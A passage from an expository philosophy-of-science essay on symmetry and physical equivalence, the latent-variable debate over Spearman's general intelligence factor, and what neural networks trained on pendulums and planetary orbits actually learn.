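ℓ² + e² = 1,

so the circular orbit is the point (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1, and the elongated orbit is the point (0.6, 0.8). The hidden symmetry turns one point into the other while keeping the energy fixed, much as an ordinary rotation changes an object's direction but not its length. It goes with a conserved quantity called the Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the orbit's long axis and is longer for more eccentric orbits. If symmetry implied physical equivalence, the two planets would be in the same situation, and clearly they aren't.

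Belot is not optimistic about finding a formal definition that picks out exactly the right symmetries, and he leaves that as a challenge to the reader. He does accept that solutions are equivalent if they differ only by a symmetry of space and time, such as a shift or a rotation. He leaves open whether some combination of the existing definitions might give a sufficient condition for equivalence.

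### Can a better definition exclude the hidden symmetry?

We can't dismiss the hidden symmetry as an accident of the mathematics. In 1926 Pauli used the corresponding symmetry of the hydrogen atom to derive its energy levels correctly, before anyone had derived them from Schrödinger's equation (Bielińska and Jacobs 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Hidden Symmetries in Physics*).

David Wallace has a better reply to Belot, which Bielińska and Jacobs discuss. The hidden symmetry belongs only to a planet and a sun by themselves. To measure the eccentricity we need a third object, such as a telescope, and the larger system no longer has the symmetry, so the rule gives no reason to treat eccentricity as unreal. Bielińska and Jacobs object that the shape of an orbit can't depend on a telescope, since an elongated orbit would be elongated even in a universe that contained nothing else. They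 add that eccentricity is a ratio of lengths within the orbit, so one axis could be measured against the other.

Their objection seems right about what makes the orbit elongated, but Wallace could still be right about how to apply the rule safely. In his version, we check whether a symmetry still holds when the system interacts with its surroundings. As Joanna Luc explains, a model can represent either an entire possible world or only part of one, and we can't tell which from the Kepler equations. We have to know that the planet has surroundings and how they could affect it, just as we had to know when the thrower's hand let go of the ball.

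Another approach is to define a symmetry as something that must preserve the important quantities, such as distances, masses and charges. This excludes the hidden symmetry, which changes the planet's distance from its sun. But Bielińska and Jacobs, following Shamik Dasgupta, point out that this is circular. We wanted to use symmetry to learn whether quantities like distance are real, but we would already have to know that to apply this definition.

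A symmetry could also be defined as a transformation that preserves both the laws and everything we can observe. Jenann Ismael and Bas van Fraassen use a narrow notion of what we observe, based on qualities such as colour, texture and smell. Bielińska and Jacobs think that this definition still counts the hidden symmetry as a symmetry, since an orbit's shape appears only over time. A broader notion that includes measured distances correctly excludes it. But Read and Møller-Nielsen argue in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries* that all definitions of this type, including their own, make symmetry redundant as a guide to what is real, because we have to find out which quantities are detectable before we can identify the symmetries.

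Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, defends arguments from symmetry against Belot by making the role of observable quantities explicit. This defense may well succeed, but the rule still isn't formal, because we can't tell from the equations alone which of their quantities people can observe.

### A reason to look for a better theory

Møller-Nielsen gives symmetry a more modest role. He prefers the motivational view, on which a symmetry between two solutions only gives us a reason to look for an account of what they have in common. Until we have one, we should treat them as representing different situations that nobody can tell apart. On the alternative, which he calls the interpretational view, we may treat them as representing the same situation once we know that a symmetry connects them.

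Newton's theory shows why he wants this extra step. Newton explained acceleration as a change in velocity relative to absolute space. If we declare absolute velocity unreal but keep the rest of his theory, we no longer have an account of what acceleration is. Later physicists supplied one by describing a spacetime with built-in straight paths, which objects follow when no force acts on them. Acceleration is then a departure from a straight path, a definition that doesn't require absolute velocity.

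The list of symmetries can also grow. Suppose we give everything in the universe an extra acceleration of 2 m/s² to the east and add a uniform gravitational field to account for it. Nothing observable changes, so acceleration now fails the test, though it passed when we only added a constant velocity. Newton–Cartan theory, a further reformulation, accommodates this symmetry by making gravity part of the structure of spacetime. So whether a quantity passes the test depends on which symmetries we have considered.

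Sometimes we need no new mathematics to interpret a symmetry. If we move all matter three metres to the left, every distance between objects stays the same, and Møller-Nielsen thinks we can deny that there is any further fact about which point of space each object occupies. Gauge transformations are different, because (0, 3) and (−2, 0) are different vectors at the same point. He thinks we need a formulation in terms of something else, such as the field, to explain how both can describe one situation. Jacobs (2022), in *Invariance, Intrinsicality and Perspicuity*, distinguishes a version of this demand that requires only an account of what the solutions have in common from a stricter version that also requires mathematics suited to that account.

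The motivational view avoids the wrong answer about orbits because it seeks a common account in order to avoid differences that nobody could detect, and astronomers can easily tell a circular orbit from an elongated one. The view is less helpful for electromagnetism. Møller-Nielsen concedes in a footnote that the Aharonov–Bohm effect raises doubts about treating the field as a complete account, and the three interpretations of the effect each give a different account of what gauge-related potentials have in common.

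### A redundancy that does some work

We could try to remove gauge freedom by grouping together all the potentials that differ only by a gauge transformation and treating each group as a single item. Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, argue that the resulting theory would lack something important. They want a theory that includes solutions on regions with holes and lets us build a solution for a large region by joining solutions for smaller ones. Their example is the field around a magnetic monopole, but Aharonov and Bohm's coil shows the difficulty more simply.

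Suppose we divide the space outside the coil into a left half and a right half that overlap slightly in front of the coil and behind it. Neither half has a hole and the field is zero in both, so a gauge transformation can set the potential to zero in each half. If we keep only the groups of gauge-equivalent potentials, each half looks exactly like empty space. Joining the two descriptions gives empty space again, however much flux the coil contains.

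Now suppose we record which gauge transformation takes us from the left description to the right one in each overlap. If we use χ = 0 in front of the coil, we need χ = Φ behind it (or −Φ, depending on the direction of the field). Both are constants, so they have no slope and leave the potential at zero. But they affect how we match the electron's phase across each overlap, and the difference between them gives the phase shift of qΦ/ħ.

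Transformations that leave the potential unchanged are the core of what Nguyen and colleagues identify as the theory's surplus structure. They are also connected with the conservation of electric charge once the theory includes charged matter, even though they look like the most useless part of the theory.

Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, reply that this sense of surplus is almost the opposite of the one in which a marked centre point is surplus in a description of a flat field. In the second sense, a theory that treats gauge-related potentials as different situations has surplus structure, and adding transformations that equate them removes it. They argue that we generally can't minimise structure in both senses at once, so anyone who wants the theory with the least surplus has to decide which sense matters.

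Even if the transformations are indispensable for joining the two halves, it doesn't follow that they themselves correspond to anything real. We chose the division into left and right, and we could have put the change in phase at the front of the coil instead of the back. The flux is the same wherever we put it.

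## The general factor of intelligence

Negative energies, advanced waves and potentials all came from equations that physicists wrote to describe nature. Psychologists often start instead with a table of test scores and calculate from it a latent variable, which nobody has measured but which might explain why the scores are correlated. The most disputed latent variable is g, the general factor of intelligence.

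### Twenty-two schoolboys

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how 22 boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to hear small differences in pitch. A correlation of 1 between two rankings would mean that they were identical, and a correlation of 0 that they were unrelated. All of Spearman's correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. Even classics and pitch had a correlation of 0.66.

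The correlations also followed a pattern. If each score is the boy's general ability multiplied by a weight, plus something specific to that subject, then the correlation between two subjects is the product of their weights. The correlations of English with the other subjects should therefore all be the same fraction of the corresponding correlations for classics.

| | French | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
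|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| English ÷ classics | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Three of the fractions are almost equal, and with only 22 boys, the fourth could easily differ by chance. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left the nature of this function to later research, though according to Science News' *Essence of g*, he came to think of it as mental energy.

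The sample was tiny, but the main finding has lasted. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues call the positive correlations a robust phenomenon, found in many populations and with many kinds of test, and reject only the usual explanation for them.

### One ability or two

Later psychologists extended Spearman's idea to several latent variables. In the factor model, each score is a weighted sum of latent variables plus noise:

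score = a·f₁ + b·f₂ + noise.

The weights a and b are the test's loadings. If the latent variables are uncorrelated and everything is in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their a's plus the product of their b's.

Suppose that a set of verbal tests all have loadings (0.7, 0.4) and a set of spatial tests all have loadings (0.7, −0.4). The correlations are then

within a group: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65

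between groups: 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.33.

A psychologist would naturally read f₁ as general ability, since it raises every score equally. The variable f₂ is then a contrast that is high for people who are better with words than with shapes.

Now replace f₁ and f₂ with (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The verbal tests now load about (0.78, 0.21) and the spatial tests (0.21, 0.78). This looks like a verbal ability and a spatial ability, with no general ability at all. But the correlations are still

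within a group: 0.78² + 0.21² ≈ 0.65

between groups: 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33.

Rotating the factors by any other angle also gives the same correlations. A model is identifiable if the data determine its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as a change of units, and this model is not identifiable. The rotation resembles gauge freedom because it changes no predictions. Whether it is harmless depends on what the psychologist wants. Either version works as a compact summary of the correlations, but "there is one general ability" and "there are two separate abilities" are different claims about the mind.

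Psychologists have formal rules for choosing a rotation, but different rules give different results. One rule makes the first latent variable account for as much of the variation in the scores as possible. If there are equal numbers of verbal and spatial tests, this selects general ability and the contrast. Another rule makes the loadings either large or close to zero, as far as possible, and this selects the two separate abilities.

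Defenders of g can reply that the two abilities needn't be uncorrelated. If the verbal tests load 0.81 on a verbal ability alone, the spatial tests load 0.81 on a spatial ability alone, and the two abilities correlate at 0.51, the test correlations are again 0.65 and 0.33. The correlation between the abilities then needs an explanation, and a general ability above both of them would provide one. Most modern accounts of g have this hierarchical form.

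A single latent variable cannot be rotated, but a good fit can still be very weak evidence for the model. For classics, French and English alone, the correlations are 0.83, 0.78 and 0.67, and weights of about 0.98, 0.84 and 0.79 reproduce all three. Three weights can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations, which is why a heading in Thomson's *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951) reads "Any three tests define a 'g'". With four tests there are six correlations but only four weights, so the model can fail to fit. Spearman's table of six measures was therefore a real test of his model, which fit fairly well.

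### Many small elements

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, had shown decades earlier that the pattern in Spearman's table does not require a general ability. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson used dice to produce imitation test scores. He argued that Spearman's evidence was consistent with either the existence or the absence of a general ability.

In Thomson's theory, the mind contains a very large number of small independent elements, later known as bonds, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 10,000 elements of equal importance. One test uses 6,400 of them, chosen at random, and another uses 3,600. On average they share 64 per cent of 3,600, or 2,304. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

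2,304 ÷ √(6,400 × 3,600) = 2,304 ÷ 4,800 = 0.48.

The correlation is 0.8 × 0.6, the square root of 64 per cent times the square root of 36 per cent. It is again a product of two weights, one for each test, so Thomson's elements produce the same pattern as Spearman's single ability, even though no element has to take part in every test.

Van der Maas and colleagues describe three objections raised by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Second, some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while two similar tests, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage can impair one skill and spare the rest, although it should affect several skills if they draw on overlapping samples of elements.

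These objections led many researchers to set the theory aside, but Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* and found that it does as well as Spearman's. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, shows how to fit the model to scores and concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

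Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, is much less favourable. He regards Thomson's model as only illustrative, notes that Thomson did not claim it described the mind's physical workings, and thinks it reduces to Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. This last objection has some merit, since the share of elements that a test uses plays the same role as Spearman's weight, and someone could call the whole pool g. But g would then name a total rather than a single cause. An illustrative model is also enough for Thomson's negative claim, because a single counterexample shows that the pattern can arise without a general ability.

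### Abilities that strengthen one another

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, which they call mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake in which several species help one another thrive. For example, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies use memory more efficiently.

In their model, each ability x grows quickly at first and then levels off. Its limit depends on a resource K, which differs from person to person and from ability to ability, and on help from the other abilities. When growth has stopped,

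xᵢ = Kᵢ + M × (the sum of the other abilities),

where M is the strength of the help. In their main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each had 16 abilities. The resources were uncorrelated, with an average of 3, and M was 0.05. Since each ability has 15 helpers, the average final level is 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12, four times what the resources alone would support.

To see where the correlations come from, we can solve the 16 equations together. Each final ability is proportional to

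Kᵢ + 0.2 × (the sum of all 16 K's).

The sum appears in every ability. If each K has a variance of 1, each ability has a variance of 1.2² + 15 × 0.2² = 2.04. Two different abilities have a covariance of 2 × 1.2 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.2² = 1.04. Their correlation is therefore 1.04 ÷ 2.04, or about 0.51, which matches the simulation's result. A one-factor model fitted the simulated scores well.

Van der Maas and colleagues object to calling the sum of the K's "g" because people can have a high sum for different reasons. One person may have high resources for memory, another may have high resources for language, and a third may have no especially low resource. On Spearman's account, by contrast, two people with the same g have the same amount of one thing.

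In this simple case, mutualism and the one-factor model predict exactly the same correlations, so no amount of test scores from adults could distinguish them. Other versions of mutualism can be distinguished. For example, if the abilities form a ring and each helps only its neighbours, no factor model gives the same correlations.

Evidence about development may also help. In the mutualism model, a person's starting level does not affect their final level, and the correlations emerge only as the abilities grow. Nancy Bayley found in 1949 that test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18. This fits mutualism, but a defender of g could also explain it, because infant tests measure very different skills from adult tests. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for their model, as would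 a measurable property that correlated perfectly with g.

They also answer the objection from brain damage. Two abilities that helped each other grow in childhood can work separately in an adult, so an injury to one may spare the other. But Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn doubt that mutualism has any clear advantage over Thomson's theory, and a mutualism model with 16 abilities can have as many as 240 separate values of M. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues argue that psychologists need mechanistic models of this type to connect the study of differences between people with the study of how thinking works.

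### What it would take for g to be real

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that to use the factor model consistently, psychologists must believe that the latent variable exists independently of anyone's measurements.

Part of their argument concerns the direction of dependence. Researchers calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status, but the higher status does not cause the pay rise. In the factor model, by contrast, the scores depend on the latent variable, so a psychologist who chooses this model for intelligence treats g as a source of the scores rather than a summary of them.

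They also point out that the model allows for error. If John scores higher than Jane, the theory gives a probability that Jane is really the more intelligent. This makes sense only if John and Jane have true positions on the latent variable. An instrumentalist who treats g as only a weighted total can't say that Jane might be more intelligent, because John's total is higher and, on this view, the total doesn't estimate anything further.

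These arguments establish what users of the factor model are committed to, but they are not evidence that g exists. Borsboom and colleagues stress that a model can fit the data even when its latent variable corresponds to nothing real. They cite a demonstration in which people tossed several coins and the researcher scored the results as test answers. The scores fit a standard latent variable model perfectly, though nobody would conclude that people differ in their ability to throw heads. Even when a latent variable exists, correlations may not show what form it takes. Correlations that fit a model with five personality factors, on which people differ by degree, fit a model with six personality types equally well.

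Borsboom and colleagues also conclude that differences in g might cause differences in scores between people, but that the factor model gives no reason to think g causes anything within an individual. Suppose Albert Einstein has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, tries some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This description includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, a model with one or two factors fitted the group's scores very well even though most individuals had a different structure of latent variables from the group.

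The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. If he is right, anyone who calls g a cause needs evidence about individuals, which correlations between people do not provide. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with spelling out the strong assumptions that such models require. Many psychologists distrust latent variables altogether. *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (Replication Index, 2024), which defends latent variables, complains that a prominent personality psychologist recently compared them to the Easter bunny.

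### Prediction and cause

Perhaps the best evidence for g is that different sets of tests seem to measure the same one. Spearman checked this at a village school, using three measures of intelligence and three of the senses. The average correlation was 0.55 among the measures of intelligence, 0.25 among those of the senses, and 0.38 between the two sets. He estimated the correlation between the common elements of the two sets by dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives about 1. A second method gave 1.04 in one version and 0.96 in another, which average 1. He concluded that the two common elements were the same.

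This result counts against the suspicion that g depends on which tests a psychologist chooses. It does not show that g is a single cause, because Thomson's elements would produce the same result. Suppose each test in one set uses a share p of the elements and each test in the other uses a share q. The average correlation is then p within the first set, q within the second and √(pq) between the two, so Spearman's calculation gives √(pq) ÷ √(pq) = 1. In the mutualism simulation, every correlation is about 0.51, both within and between sets, so the calculation again gives 1.

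The predictive power of g has the same limitation. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement that g is at the top of the hierarchy of abilities, and says that more specific abilities refine long-term forecasts of important social outcomes. But a total can predict well without being a single cause. If success in some job depends on a random half of Thomson's 10,000 elements, it correlates with the total at √0.5, or about 0.71. Van der Maas and colleagues have no objection to using g as an index for prediction. Thomson criticized the general factor, but he was also one of the busiest testers of his time. *An intelligent Scotland* reports that his one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in a single year.

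Defenders of a single cause of g would have a much stronger case if they could identify it. Researchers have proposed mental processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons, among others. Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that ample evidence showed these matter for intelligence, but that none was generally accepted as the single cause of g. A high loading on g doesn't identify the cause either. In their simulations, an ability could have the highest loading because it influenced all the others or because all the others influenced it.

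We could learn more from an intervention than from another table of correlations. If training improves only the skill peculiar to one test, Spearman's model predicts no change in the other scores. In the mutualism simulation, raising one resource by one standard deviation before the abilities mature raises the corresponding ability by 0.84 standard deviations and each of the other 15 by 0.14. But such a small effect on the other abilities would be easy to miss, and a defender of g could say that the training had slightly raised general ability.

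## Neural networks trained on physical systems

When researchers train a neural network on the motion of a pendulum or a planet, they already know which quantities govern that motion, so they can look for them among the network's latent variables. Psychologists cannot check g this way, because nobody knows the true causes of test scores.

### Angles seen from the Sun

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built a network called SciNet, based on a simplified picture of how physicists work. Its encoder compresses a set of observations into a few numbers, called latent variables. Its decoder receives those numbers and a question, and must answer without access to the original observations. Training adjusts both parts until the answers are accurate, so the latent variables have to contain the information needed to answer the questions. The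 researchers then plotted the latent variables against known physical quantities.

In one test, SciNet predicted the motion of a damped pendulum, modelled as a weight on a spring. Its encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds, and the network had to predict the weight's position at a given time up to ten seconds. Only the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damping varied. After training, the typical error was below 2 per cent of the size of the swing. Of SciNet's three latent variables, one followed the damping almost linearly, another followed the stiffness, and the third hardly changed. In a different test, with two colliding particles and a single latent variable, that variable followed the particles' total angular momentum.

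In the best-known test, the encoder received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth on one date, and the network had to predict both directions in the following weeks. Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations, enough to cover the lifetime of Copernicus, and assumed circular orbits. The review *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) reports a prediction error below 0.4 per cent. The two latent variables the network learned were weighted sums of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although the training data contained only angles seen from Earth.

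This happened because Iten and colleagues let the latent variables change only by a fixed amount each week. The direction of Mars from Earth can't follow that rule, since Mars usually drifts forwards against the stars but goes backwards for about ten weeks roughly every two years. The angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun do follow it, advancing by 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week. So do the sum of the two angles, which advances by 10.6 degrees, and the difference, which advances by 3.2. The network could therefore store mixtures of the two angles instead of the angles themselves.

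Iten and colleagues claim a little too much when they describe the result as a switch to a heliocentric representation. In Tycho Brahe's system, the Sun circles a stationary Earth while Mars circles the Sun. The direction of the Sun from Earth is always the direction of Earth from the Sun plus 180 degrees, so Tycho's system needs the same two angles as that of Copernicus. The latent variables include the motion of Mars around the Sun, which no observation recorded directly, but they do not indicate which body is at rest.

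The rule also depends on the orbits being circular. The real orbit of Mars is an ellipse, and the planet's true angle runs up to 11 degrees ahead of or behind one that advances steadily. With real data, the rule would favour the steady angle, which astronomers use in their calculations but which usually differs from Mars's true angle. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), which repeated the experiment and again found that two latent variables were enough, states the condition that the hidden quantities must evolve uniformly. Iten and colleagues also acknowledge that what makes a good representation is "a choice we have to make".

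### Counting the variables in a film

SciNet received measured angles and positions. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues started from video, in which each frame of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours contains 49,152 numbers. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire, and asked how many variables are needed to describe each one.

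They first trained a network to predict the next frames, with a bottleneck of latent variables in the middle. Each moment of the film then became a point in the space of those variables. They found how many dimensions the points actually fill by measuring how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface it multiplies the number by 4, and in four dimensions by 16. A second network then compressed the latent variables into exactly as many variables as the dimensions found.

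A double pendulum, one arm hanging from another, needs four variables: an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. According to Columbia Engineering's account of the work (2022), the program's answer was 4.7. Ordinary rounding would give 5, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, 4, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. This is sensible for a pendulum, but it relies on knowledge of mechanics, although Chen and colleagues say the method needs no prior knowledge of the physics. It is also less safe for the fire, for which the program returned 24 variables, because temperatures and gas concentrations need not come in such pairs.

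The researchers then tried to interpret the four variables. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables each time, but the variables were different.

Yet the four variables together contained much of the information a physicist would want. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from all four, using the known values for 30 per cent of the data. It recovered both angles with errors of about 10 degrees and the angular velocities with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. These errors were smaller than those from other summaries of the same size. So a set of variables can encode the angles and speeds, at least roughly, even though no single variable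 in it is an angle or a speed. A follow-up, *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), scores learned variables partly by how much information they share with the ones people use. That score is useful for testing a method, but researchers can calculate it only for systems whose variables they already know.

### Why nonlinear variables are harder to fix

A psychologist can rotate two factors by any angle and get an equally good model. In the linear case, requiring the variables to be independent often removes this ambiguity. Suppose two independent variables are each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so that their possible pairs fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's far right corner, the second new variable must be zero, while elsewhere it can take other values. The new variables are therefore not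 independent and can be rejected. This method fails only if more than one of the original variables follows a bell curve, because the joint distribution of two independent bell curves of equal width is the same after any rotation.

Neural networks can also transform variables nonlinearly, so requiring the variables to be independent no longer singles out one set. Suppose we describe SciNet's pendulums by their percentiles of stiffness and damping, and the two are independent. We can convert each percentile into a position on a bell curve (the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above average), rotate the axes by 45 degrees, and convert the results back into percentiles. The two new percentiles are also independent, but each mixes stiffness and damping.

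| Pendulum | Stiffness | Damping | New variable 1 | New variable 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 76 | 76 |
| B | 50 | 84 | 24 | 76 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The new variables are independent and evenly spread, like the old ones. A decoder that first undoes the conversion makes exactly the same predictions. But each new variable mixes stiffness with damping, and we could have used any other angle, or one that changes from place to place.

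Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that whenever a model has two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many other models imply the same data, and in these every new variable depends on all the old ones. A learning method therefore cannot separate the true factors using unlabelled data alone. It also needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well, and that bias has to suit the data.

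SciNet's training included a penalty for dependence between the latent variables, which Iten and colleagues expected to put different physical parameters into different variables. This happened in the pendulum test, but by the theorem, independence can't have been the whole reason, since the mixed variables in the table are independent too. Some other preference in the training must have helped. Such a result is hard to rely on, because Locatello and colleagues found in their own experiments that researchers apparently could not identify the networks with well-separated variables without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the usual measures of separation do not always agree about which networks have it.

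Extra information can restore identifiability. The most direct kind is labels for some of the examples, but data from several settings can also help. Suppose a second workshop makes pendulums whose stiffness, on the bell-curve scale, has twice the standard deviation, while their damping varies as before. The true variables are still independent in the new data, but the two mixed ones now have a correlation of 0.6, so we can reject them. Assumptions can help too. The restriction in the solar-system test narrowed the choice to weighted sums, though it did not separate the two angles.

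If an experimenter loosens only the spring of pendulum A, turning it into pendulum C, one true variable changes and the other stays at 50, while both mixed variables change from 76 to 50. With enough pairs from such interventions, we can reject every mixture, though we still can't tell stiffness from percentiles of stiffness. The experimenter doesn't have to tell the program which property changed, but does have to know that only one did, and the films don't contain that information.

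### A network that predicts orbits

In a much larger test on planets, Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and based the shapes of the orbits on what astronomers know about planets around other stars. Each sequence contained 1,000 observations, either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and turned each bin into a token, so that the network could predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word.

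On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than from assuming the planet would stay where it was.

To find out whether the network had also acquired Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues tested how it generalised from a few examples. They call their method an inductive bias probe. It examines the network's outputs, whereas an ordinary probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. They created 100 small tasks in which the correct output was a weighted sum of quantities in the Newtonian state (the relative positions, relative velocities and masses). For each task, they trained a copy of the network on 100 examples and recorded its outputs for other orbits. If the network relied on the Newtonian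 state, orbits in nearly the same state should receive nearly the same outputs. Often they did not, and orbits in very different states received similar outputs.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict gravitational force, which for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points, the network predicted the forces on the planets of our solar system poorly. They also applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions for 10,000 simulated systems. On five samples of these predictions, the search returned five different formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of them didn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law on all five samples when the predictions came from a simple model that received the true state.

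The five formulas were fitted to samples from one trained network, which computes one fixed function. Vafa and colleagues write that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but it's more likely that no short formula fitted its predictions and the search returned a different bad one each time. This is still evidence against the network having learned Newton's law, since the search would have found that law easily.

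In these simulations a planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path, so a light planet and one a thousand times heavier can follow the same orbit, although the force on the second is a thousand times greater. The force therefore can't be calculated from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two force values from every test system. They avoided the problem in their test on our own solar system by rescaling the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions reveal both masses, and the search still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/eʳ.

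Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and most of the results were poor. The models received 10 force values out of 450 for each of five solar systems, and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

A result from the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn what their training task requires. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. What the original task requires can still include a lot of information about the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves identified the colour with more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch.

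### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released to find out why it failed. The tokens for neighbouring bins start out no more related than any other two tokens, so the network has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the learned tokens explained only 86 per cent of the variation, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map can't work out distances, let alone forces.

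This is at most part of the explanation. The same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have handled them more precisely than this reading suggests. Liu and colleagues accept that a network could in principle store the map in a nonlinear form, which a linear reading would miss.

They then trained new networks on plain coordinates instead of tokens, and added noise to the training data to keep small errors from building up. They also varied the context length, the number of earlier positions the network can use. They report that with a long context the network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues it, as Kepler would have done, while with a short one it computes forces. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu describes the change between the two as sharp.

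The arithmetic of a single step helps to explain this. Over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. In the units of Liu and colleagues, the time step Δt is 0.2 and a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards the Sun. Suppose its x coordinate was 0.98 one step ago and is now 1.00. A straight line would take it to 1.02, but on a circular orbit it returns to 0.98. The correction for gravity is therefore −0.04, or −1 × 0.2². At distance 2 the correction is only −0.01, because gravity there is a quarter as strong. A network given only two positions can predict well by learning this correction, which amounts to learning the inverse-square law.

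A network with a long context can predict a planet's orbit without calculating the force. Every ellipse with the Sun at a focus satisfies r = ℓ − Ax − By for some numbers ℓ, A and B. The network can calculate these numbers from three past positions, and they describe the whole orbit.

A network with a short context could still calculate the ellipse. The Sun's pull was equally strong in all these training examples, so two nearby positions are enough to determine the orbit. The experiment therefore shows which calculation training tends to produce. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the evidence for ellipses comes from the new networks rather than the one Vafa and colleagues trained, and the new networks never had to deal with different masses.

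Both kinds of network can predict orbits accurately, so a formal rule that considers only how well a network fits the orbits can't settle whether to look inside it for forces or for the shape of an ellipse. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, since Newton's laws cover both elliptical orbits and chaotic motion, while ellipses don't help with chaotic motion. That is a good reason to think more varied data would make a network more likely to use forces, though no single network in these experiments had to predict both kinds of motion.

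The short context is a formal restriction that can be stated without referring to gravity. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's equation needs only the present position and velocity. A program might have found that a short context was enough by shortening it until its predictions got worse. Lemos and colleagues, whom Vafa and colleagues cite, built in far more. They imposed Newton's laws of motion on the design of a network, trained it on orbits, and did recover the law of gravity from it.

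### Parts that represent and wholes that represent

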